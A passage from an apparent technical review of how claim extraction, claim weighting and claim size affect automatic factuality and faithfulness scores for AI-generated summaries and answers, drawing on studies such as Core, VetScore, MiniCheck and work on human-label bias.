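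Their remedy, Core, selects which claims count after extraction and before checking. It chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No selected claim may imply another, which removes repetition, and a minimum share of the selected claims must follow from the text they came from, which limits invented claims.

The weights measure how informative each claim is. For biographies, the researchers start with statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A model estimates the probability of a claim given each of these statements. The weight is the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core also excludes claims that these general statements already imply.

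A text about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield four claims: he was a pilot; he was the Command Module Pilot; he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11; and he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Each claim implies the ones before it, so Core can keep only one, and the weights favour the last. If the text had given the wrong year, the plain average would be 3/4, but Core would give 0/1. Core therefore undoes some of the splitting and removes partial credit. Dropping the three shorter claims shouldn't hide an error, because if one of them were false, the longest claim would be false too.

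| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mostly obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mostly repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Jiang and colleagues also inserted false facts into ordinary biographies and then padded them with obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

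This is good evidence that Core resists deliberate padding, but weaker evidence that it scores ordinary text better, since the researchers did not compare the scores with human verdicts. Core lowered the score of ordinary biographies by about 4 points and that of ordinary medical answers by 12 (from 83.4% to 71.3%). Either the original medical score was inflated or Core removed claims that deserved credit.

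Padding can also be unintentional. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gave credit for song titles, near-duplicates and irrelevant facts. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. More than 90% of the extracted claims counted as supported, although the answer gave no facts about Suarez.

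When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4–7 points for biographies and 11–15 points for general questions, excluding the model that answered in a few words. The true effect is probably smaller, because where the two annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Summaries may contain less irrelevant material than these answers, but a summary would still get credit twice for a point it states in both its opening and its conclusion.

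### Weighting claims by harm

Another way to handle minor claims is to keep them but give them less weight. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) do this in *VETSCORE*, where they check veterinary answers against the passages those answers cite. They decided against filters such as VeriScore and Core because a filter might remove a claim that matters to a patient, citing MedScore's finding that both often omitted content from medical answers.

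In VetScore, a language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm that could result if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A drug dose gets 5, the number of dogs in a study gets 2, and the name of a statistical test gets 1. If wᵢ is the rating of claim i, and vᵢ is 1 when the cited passages support the claim and 0 when they don't, the score is

1 − [sum of wᵢᵖ × (1 − vᵢ)] ÷ [sum of wᵢᵖ], with p = 2.426.

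The researchers chose this value of p so that, when all five ratings are equally common, claims rated 5 account for half of the total weight. A claim rated 5 has a weight of 49.6, and one rated 2 has a weight of 5.4. Suppose a passage contains one dose rated 5 and four details rated 2. If exactly one of these claims is unsupported, the plain average is 0.80 whichever claim it is, but VetScore is 0.30 if it is the dose and 0.92 if it is one of the details.

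Experts agreed only moderately on the harm ratings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46), and weighting claims by harm did little to bring the scores closer to those based on the experts' labels. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the correlation was 0.727 with harm weights and 0.732 without them. The weights did help when the researchers added up the harm of the unsupported claims in each passage without dividing by the total, raising the correlation from 0.655 to 0.726. If one passage contains only an unsupported dose and another contains only an unsupported minor detail, the weighted sum distinguishes them, while the normalized score is 0 for both.

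Kartáč and colleagues also ran a rare direct test of how much splitting mistakes change a score. They inspected 120 passages, most about a sentence long, and found problems in the claims from 11. In five cases the claims changed the meaning slightly, in three the model had not split the text far enough, in two it had left a reference such as "the same cohort" unexplained, and in one the claims were uninformative. They corrected all 11 lists of claims by hand and reran the rest of the procedure.

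The scores of the 11 passages changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 passages. Four scores didn't change, and three changed by more than 0.1, including one that fell from 1.000 to 0.733, the largest change. Five of the seven changed scores fell, so the faulty claims more often made a passage look better than it was. These mistakes hardly affect an average over many passages, but they could mislead someone who relies on the score of a single passage.

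The test doesn't measure the effect of dropped claims, because the researchers found no omissions in the 120 passages. That result is compatible with omissions in up to about 2.5% of passages. It also depends on what counts as an omission. In one case, the original text called the drug ponazuril a credible option because it is the main product the body makes from another drug, and the claims left out the "because". In another, the claims lost the link between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Kartáč and colleagues class both as changes of meaning, whereas Hu and colleagues count missing logical relations as omissions.

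### Content recall

Many methods calculate content recall, the share of the source's important content that a summary includes. They extract claims from both texts and count how many of the source's claims, called the reference list, appear among the summary's. Extraction can omit claims from either text, and the effect on the recall score depends on which text they came from.

The pool summary includes three of the newspaper item's five points: the vote, the reason for it and the petition.

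| What the extractor drops | Content recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The petition, from the summary's claims | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| The discovery of the cracks in March, from the reference list | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The petition, from the reference list | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Omitting a claim from the summary's list can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Omitting one from the reference list raises recall if the summary left that point out and lowers it if the summary included it. The error is again m × (a − b), where m is now the share of the reference's points missing from its list, a is the summary's recall of the points still on the list, and b is its recall of the missing ones. In the third row of the table, the error is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0) = 0.15.

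*Beyond Precision* evaluates long answers rather than summaries, and its procedure can miss content from both the answer and the source documents. A language model extracts reference facts from retrieved documents, and a separate prompt is used to check whether the answer covers each fact. This second prompt contains only the claims extracted from the answer, so the answer gets no credit for content that the extractor dropped. The prompt for reference facts instructs the model to avoid "general statements that apply to many things" and to prefer specific or unusual facts. If a document's overall message is general, it may be left off the reference list, and an answer that ignores it would not lose any points.

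The reference lists are also short. They average 7.4 facts for LongFact questions, so one fact changes an answer's recall by about 14 points.

*Beyond Precision* includes a version of recall that weights facts by importance. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The procedure rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them. Suppose the pool item's five points have weights of 2 for the vote, 1.5 for its reason, 1.5 for the £2 million, 1 for the petition and 0.5 for the discovery in March. Weighted recall is then 4.5/6.5, or 0.69. Omitting the March detail from the reference list raises recall by only 0.06, compared with 0.15 without weights. Omitting the £2 million raises it by 0.21, to 0.90, so the loss of an important fact inflates recall more when facts are weighted.

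Claim size affects content recall by changing how the two lists match. *LongRecall* (2025) counts a reference fact as covered if one or more generated facts together imply it. For example, a reference fact may say that the council voted on Tuesday to close the Pier Street pool, while the summary's list splits this into three small claims. A program that compares claims one pair at a time would miss the match, and testing every combination is impractical because 20 claims can form more than a million. The coverage prompt in *Beyond Precision* avoids both problems by showing the judge all the claims at once.

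*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* compares three ways to find what an answer has left out of a set of background texts. The first splits the answer and the texts into small claims and tests whether the claims imply one another. The second writes questions about the facts, answers them from each text and compares the answers. The third, an end-to-end method, gives a language model the question, the background texts and the whole answer, and asks it to list the covered and missing facts. All three calculate recall as the number of covered facts divided by the total number of covered and missing facts.

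In a manual check of 50 cases, the method that compares claims produced completely correct output in 48%, the method that compares answers to questions in 66%, and the end-to-end method in 88%. The researchers attribute the poor result for claims mainly to the loss of context when a model compares them in isolation. The end-to-end method was less dependable on longer background texts, where it sometimes failed to recognize the same fact in different words. Its results also varied more with the choice of model.

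The size of the units also changed the scores. On 500 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average recall of 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. The researchers think the question-based scores were lower because the questions covered more of the small facts in the background texts. This gap of 0.12 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models they tested, which was 0.05 with one method and 0.10 with the other.

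A score based on units broader than single claims may be less sensitive to how finely the extractor splits the text. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, check each claim in an answer and measure how well the claims cover the aspects of the topic that the answer should discuss. An extractor could split the facts about one aspect into three claims or ten without changing the number of aspects. But an answer could then get credit for an aspect while leaving out its most important fact.

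VeriScore uses its target K instead of a reference list. K is the median number of claims in the answers under test, so it changes when researchers add or remove a model. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models. Their untrained model's final VeriScore was 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.

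## Whether splitting helps a checker find errors

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argue in *MiniCheck* that a checker has to consider every fact in a sentence, but when they tested whether it needs a separate list of claims to do so, they found little benefit. In their example, a language model describing an interview wrote that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects only the one about labour. A checker that reads the whole sentence might accept it, since the expert does disagree with the airlines about something. Splitting the sentence into four claims makes the error much easier to see, because one of the claims is that experts disagree with the airlines about the weather.

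### Conflicting results from similar tests

Kamoi and colleagues had earlier found in *WiCE* that their checker, an entailment model, judged Wikipedia sentences more accurately when a language model first split them into claims. Tang and colleagues used the same splitting prompt and included the same Wikipedia data in a collection of ten datasets. A sentence passed only if the checker accepted all its claims, usually two to four.

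Across the collection, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% on split ones. (Guessing would give 50%.) Splitting raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the test set from $107 to $212. For seven smaller checkers, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. Even on the Wikipedia sentences, the effect depended on the checker. One small model gained 5.6 points from splitting, while GPT-4 lost 2.8.

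Four of the ten datasets consist of summaries. The table gives the percentage balanced accuracy before and after splitting, and the last column gives the average across these four datasets.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail news | XSum news | Interviews | Council meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7 → 70.1 | 76.5 → 74.3 | 71.4 → 70.9 | 79.9 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 73.7 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 version) | 69.9 → 65.9 | 74.3 → 71.7 | 73.6 → 69.2 | 77.3 → 77.4 | 73.8 → 71.1 |
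| AlignScore | 52.4 → 65.6 | 71.4 → 68.3 | 69.2 → 71.2 | 72.6 → 73.2 | 66.4 → 69.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 → 62.4 | 61.5 → 64.5 | 69.5 → 64.5 | 71.0 → 70.0 | 63.3 → 65.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 65.2 → 65.2 | 54.5 → 51.2 | 63.7 → 58.0 | 62.8 → 55.2 | 61.6 → 57.4 |

Splitting raised GPT-4's score on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which have about three sentences each, and lowered it on the XSum summaries, which are nearly always a single sentence. But splitting did not consistently help with longer summaries, since MiniCheck lost four points on the same CNN/Daily Mail set. It did not always help the weakest checkers either. SummaC-Conv had the lowest average before splitting and lost the most.

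The two large gains, for AlignScore and SummaC-ZS on CNN/Daily Mail, may have little to do with claim size. Both checkers' accuracy on whole summaries was close to chance with the default cut-off, set at the middle of their score range. When Tang and colleagues chose the cut-off using separate validation data, accuracy on whole summaries rose to 62.6% and 63.0%, near what splitting achieved. Under the strict rule, splitting gives a checker that accepts too many summaries more chances to reject one. A better cut-off can have a similar effect without the extra computation.

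Tang and colleagues had also trained their own models to handle several facts at once. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two separate sentences, then wrote versions with one of those sentences missing. The models had to accept the claim when given the full document and reject it when a sentence was missing, so checking only part of the claim wasn't enough. This training may be why the Flan-T5 version did worse when claims were split.

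GPT-4's accuracy also barely changed when it received a whole summary and judged every sentence at once, rather than one sentence at a time. It was 72.3% on the interviews and 79.7% on the council meetings, and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. Rewriting sentences to stand alone changed a third of the sentences in these two datasets but left GPT-4's average over the whole collection at 75.3%. Tang and colleagues still consider splitting useful when someone needs to know which part of a sentence is wrong or has to search for evidence on each fact.

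### Three prompts and three checkers

Hu and colleagues set out to explain why such results conflict. They tested fact-checking rather than summaries, using 382 Wikipedia sentences, 400 political claims, 184 ChatGPT answers and 396 Bing Chat answers. The Wikipedia sentences were the shortest, averaging 34 tokens, and the Bing Chat answers the longest, averaging 352. GPT-4o-mini split each text with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The checkers were AlignScore, a larger MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o-mini did not check the Wikipedia sentences.

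Each claim was a separate search query on Wikipedia or Google, while an unsplit text was a single query. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Political claims | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
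| | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat answers | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting improved AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that it generally helps weak checkers and tends to harm strong ones. They point out a similar pattern in an earlier study of the same ChatGPT answers, where splitting helped when ChatGPT was the checker and hurt when GPT-4 was.

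The benefit to AlignScore is smaller than it looks from the count. Its best score in the table is 56.9%, so splitting only took it from roughly chance level to slightly above it. The benefit also depended on which model did the splitting. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the claims, AlignScore improved in only 6 of 12 comparisons, while the counts for the other two checkers hardly changed (3 of 12 and 4 of 9).

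Hu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which can give a very different impression from balanced accuracy. On the ChatGPT answers, the FActScore prompt raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to 67.5, although its balanced accuracy fell slightly. The published rates imply that 99 of the 184 answers were supported. MiniCheck accepted 38 of these before splitting and 80 after, but it also accepted more of the 85 unsupported answers, 58 instead of 21. A checker that accepted every answer would have an F1 of about 70. With the same claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer of the supported answers, 47 instead of 78. In both cases, splitting changed how readily the checker accepted answers more than how well it distinguished supported answers from unsupported ones.

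MiniCheck probably became more lenient because, like AlignScore, it compares a text with each search result separately and keeps the highest score. A whole answer therefore passes only if a single result supports everything in it. Before splitting, AlignScore accepted only one of the 208 supported Bing Chat answers. After splitting, each claim can be supported by a different web page. Summaries have less to gain from this, at least when the whole source fits into the checker's input.

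Bad splits also account for some of the losses. In another test, GPT-4o reviewed the claims from the FActScore and VeriScore prompts for the kinds of error that Hu and colleagues had identified, and rewrote faulty lists. It could also leave a short text unsplit. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for the FActScore prompt and from 67.3% to 68.3% for the VeriScore prompt. After the repairs, checking claims from either prompt was more accurate than checking the unsplit text on all three collections, but only by 0.1 to 3.0 points. The repairs also required a stronger model than the one that wrote the original claims.

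### Longer texts and the cost of extra claims

Hu and colleagues expected splitting to help more with complex texts, so they lengthened each Wikipedia sentence in their test material by adding the sentences that came before it. With MiniCheck as the checker, accuracy on unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting with any of the three prompts now did slightly better, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. But some labels may be wrong, because each longer text kept the label of its last sentence even though the added sentences could contain errors.

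Splitting changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.1 points on the full ChatGPT answers. On short claims taken from those answers, it lowered accuracy with every prompt, by 1.0 to 3.1 points.

In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues controlled both the length of the text and the number of claims. They combined single-sentence claims from the Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and had GPT-4o split each text into an exact number of claims. The table shows some of the resulting F1 scores.

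| Sentences in the text | Not split | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting longer texts into more claims helped up to a point and then became harmful. The best number of claims was generally no higher than the number of sentences, so the best unit was about a sentence or larger. This supports dividing a long text before checking it, but not dividing its sentences into single facts.

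Hu and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where kₒ is the complexity of the original text and k_d the lower complexity of the claims. Let eᵣ be the probability that one search introduces an error, Eᵣ the accumulated probability over all the claims, and E_d the probability that splitting itself introduces an error. Then

accuracy without splitting = A(kₒ) × (1 − eᵣ)

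accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − Eᵣ).

They did not measure the error terms, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each search goes wrong 2% of the time. With four claims, the chance that at least one search goes wrong, Eᵣ, is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Suppose also that splitting introduces an error 5% of the time.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole text, A(kₒ) | 65% | 88% |
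| Accuracy on single claims, A(k_d) | 85% | 93% |
| Result without splitting | 63.7% | 86.2% |
| Result with splitting | 74.5% | 81.5% |

With the same claims and searches, splitting raises the weak checker's score by almost 11 points and lowers the strong checker's by almost 5. If the checker has the whole source and needs no search, both search terms drop out of the calculation. The strong checker then scores 88.0% without splitting and 0.93 × 0.95 = 88.4% with it, so splitting makes almost no difference. Losses in fact-checking experiments may therefore overstate how much splitting harms the checking of summaries.

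The formula also uses accuracy on a single claim as the accuracy on the whole list, so it leaves out the increase in wrong rejections that comes from checking more claims under the strict rule.

### The claim size that suits a checker

If checkers differ in how much they can handle at once, each might work best with claims of a particular size. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims from the FActScore biographies. They started with single facts and repeatedly merged pairs to make claims of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also split the single facts further, which produced some trivial claims, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a book called The String. They measured claim size by atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts, so a single fact has an atomicity of 0 and a four-fact claim has an atomicity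 of 2.

The checker's confidence, measured for each claim size (the number of facts in a claim), is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model about claims with two facts, and a T5 model trained for this task about claims with four. For the same model, changing the prompt could change which size gave the highest confidence.

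Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split again or stop. They rewarded it when splitting made the checker more confident. On claims with two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on claims from Perplexity AI's biographies. On claims from ChatGPT's biographies, accuracy didn't rise even though confidence did. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the trained program's accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for four fixed prompts.

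Accuracy is hard to interpret here as well. When the checker saw worked examples instead of evidence, all four fixed prompts scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, probably because the checker gave every claim the same verdict. The experiment is good evidence that different checkers are most confident at different claim sizes, but not that they are most accurate at those sizes. Adapting the splitter to the checker may still be worthwhile. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also trains a splitter on a checker's feedback, and Tran and colleagues cite a gain of up to 6.24 points in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) for its method.

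### Matching evidence to each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the benefit of splitting depends on the evidence that comes with each claim. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, each with news articles published around the time of the event, and split them into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim as true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences that justified the label.

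The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours under different conditions. In one, it received the whole rumour and all the evidence. In another, it also received the separate claims, with the full evidence repeated after each. In a third, each claim came only with the sentences that annotators had marked for it. Splitting significantly improved the results only in the third condition. Repeating all the evidence did not help and often made the results worse, both on the rumours and on two other fact-checking collections.

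Many summary checkers resemble the second condition, because they compare every claim with the entire source. FENICE is closer to the third, because it first looks for the source sentence that best matches a claim. But an automatic search may not select sentences as well as the annotators did, and Akhter and colleagues could test the third condition only on their own rumours, because the other two collections lack these annotations. The annotators' selection also removes distracting text, so part of the improvement might appear even if the model received the unsplit rumour with only the marked sentences.

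The model's input could also include a verdict on each claim, from either the annotators or another model. When those verdicts contained mistakes, a verdict of "unverified" harmed the final judgement much less than a confident wrong answer did. This matters for any procedure that requires a yes-or-no verdict on a claim that has lost its context.

Tran and colleagues, who developed the splitting method CREDENCE, report that splitting improved fact-checking. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and compared its performance on whole and split claims from five public collections. A split statement's final verdict was the one most of its claims received.

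This majority rule would be a poor choice for checking faithfulness, because a statement with two true claims and one false one would pass. The test also contains few cases where the rule would clearly fail. Tran and colleagues removed health claims that fact-checkers had labelled unproven or a mixture of true and false, which made up about 44% of that test set. They counted political claims rated "half true" as supported, whereas Hu and colleagues counted them as unsupported. A method that overlooks one false part of a claim could therefore do well in Tran and colleagues' study and badly in Hu and colleagues'.

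### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

| Study | Text | Evidence | How verdicts combine | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences | Cited web pages | Harmonic mean | Gain with an entailment model |
| Tang and colleagues | Mostly sentences and short summaries | Supplied with each text | Strict rule | Little change on average |
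| Hu and colleagues | Single sentences to long answers | A separate search for each claim | Harmonic mean | Gains for the weakest checker, mostly losses for the others |
| Akhter and colleagues | Complex rumours | All of it repeated, or sentences chosen for each claim | A model reads the claims together | Gain only with chosen sentences |
| Tran and colleagues | Fact-checking claims | Retrieved for each claim | Majority | Gain |

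Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the checkers. A model that tends to overlook part of a long sentence can gain more from short claims than one trained to look at every part. But a checker's strength alone can't explain the results, since splitting made SummaC-Conv, a weak checker, less accurate on summaries. Cut-offs also matter, because splitting can make one checker stricter and another more lenient.

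The most important difference between fact-checking and checking summaries is where the evidence comes from. In fact-checking, splitting a claim changes what the search finds as well as what the checker reads, so a gain may be due to better evidence and a loss to worse evidence. Dey and Collomosse's experiment shows how large the losses can be when a system searches separately for who, what and when. A summary checker with a short source has little to gain or lose from such changes in evidence. The closest match to that situation is the set of GPT-4 results on summaries, where the average barely changed.

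The checkers in these experiments are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger checkers should benefit less from splitting complex sentences, but stronger extractors should also make fewer mistakes, so the formula doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

### Testing the human labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with labels, most of which come from people. If people overlook small errors, a checker that finds those errors will appear to raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that human labels for summaries often behave like an average of the verdicts on individual sentences, a tendency they call averaging bias.

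Their test compares two correlations. A judge, here a language model, marks each sentence of a summary as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. The minimum of these marks represents the strict rule and the mean represents averaging. If annotators follow the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the human label always equals the minimum, so their correlation is 1. The correlation with the mean has to be lower. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, its square is

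M × pᴹ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹).

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the squared correlation between the minimum and the mean is 2.43/2.71, so the correlation is 0.95. If the mean matches the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, either the annotators didn't follow the strict rule or the judge made too many mistakes.

The judge's mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm in a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the mean from 1 to 0.67, but the minimum from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes would be acceptable. On AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the judge can be wrong about at most 17.5% of sentences. On AggreFact-Other, which mostly contains answers to questions, the limit is 32.2%. On DiverSumm, which has longer summaries, and HaluEval, which has news summaries, any error rate below 50% is acceptable.

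The next table gives the correlations for all five judges, with the minimum first and the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
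| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean has a clear advantage only on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and neither is good evidence about people who judge summaries. In AggreFact-Other, badly split text left most of the sampled sentences unusable. The minimum also did better than the mean there for four of the five judges when the judges gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks and the researchers compared rankings instead of raw values.

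HaluEval assumes that its reference summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. The mean beats the minimum here too, although no annotators judged the summaries, so something other than averaging by annotators can produce the pattern. Some of the reference summaries contain stray website text that the article doesn't support, which would lower the minimum even though the summary is labelled "faithful".

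On the other two collections, the differences are small and go in both directions. Zhang and colleagues reply that labels can be strongly biased even when the difference is small. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean was ahead by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging. The simulation is a fair reason not to assume the labels are sound, but it isn't evidence that they are biased.

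The judges may also be less accurate than the test requires. On AggreFact-CNN their estimated error rates were 12–16%, below the limit of 17.5%, but the estimates come from only 82 sentences. The 95% confidence intervals reach 22–26%, so every judge could be over the limit. The calculation also assumes that judges miss errors as often as they raise false alarms. The judges were prompted to mark a sentence as unfaithful when in doubt, which probably produces more false alarms, and these hurt the minimum more than missed errors do.

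Zhang and colleagues' manual review provides more direct evidence. All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. The annotator confirmed errors in 50% to 89% of the sentences that all five flagged, depending on the collection. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the manager was six games from winning the title. Other errors were trivial, such as a line inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news.

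Confirming an error in a summary labeled faithful doesn't show why the label was wrong. For about 30% of the AggreFact-CNN summaries, the original annotators marked individual errors instead of giving an overall verdict, and a summary with any marked error was labeled unfaithful. If one of these summaries was wrongly labeled faithful, the annotators must have missed the error or disagreed that it was one.

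### The same pattern inside sentences

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with smaller units, using about 10,000 summary sentences with human labels from TofuEval and MSumBench. Gemma-3-27B split each sentence into about five claims with the FActScore prompt, and the same five judges checked every claim. The mean of the claim verdicts matched the sentence labels better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation on TofuEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum, and on MSumBench it was 0.28 for the mean and 0.20 for the minimum.

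All five judges agreed on at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. An annotator examined ten such sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence had the wrong resolution number, 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another stated that a city would provide land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms.

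The labels therefore miss small errors. But in the other 11 of the 20 cases, the review didn't confirm an error in the sentence, even though all five judges had flagged a claim. Mistakes by the extractor or the judges could explain much of the mean's advantage, especially since there are five claims per sentence and a single false alarm can bring the minimum to 0.

### How agreement can favour the wrong claim size

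The interviews and council meetings in Tang and colleagues' experiment come from TofuEval, so some of the sentences labeled faithful there probably contain errors like the wrong resolution number. Such errors could reverse a comparison between two checkers. Suppose, for example, that annotators label 900 sentences faithful and 100 unfaithful, but miss a small error in 50 of the 900. One checker judges single facts and the other judges whole sentences, and neither rejects a truly faithful sentence.

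| | Single facts | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 100 labelled unfaithful | 88 | 86 |
| Flagged among the 50 with a missed error | 40 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy against the human labels | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Balanced accuracy against corrected labels | 92.7% | 80.3% |

The checker that judges whole sentences appears slightly better when measured against the human labels, but it is 12 points worse against corrected labels. If the 40 extra flags were instead false alarms caused by bad splits, it would be correct to count them as mistakes, as the human labels do. The agreement scores would be the same in both cases.

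Lenient labels also favour procedures that average their verdicts. Switching from the average to the strict rule could catch more errors but reduce agreement with the labels, even with the same claims and verdicts.

A researcher could resolve much of this by rechecking only the texts that get different verdicts at two claim sizes, without telling the annotator which procedure flagged what. Judging by Yu and colleagues' relabelling of RAGTruth, such a recheck could change the results considerably.
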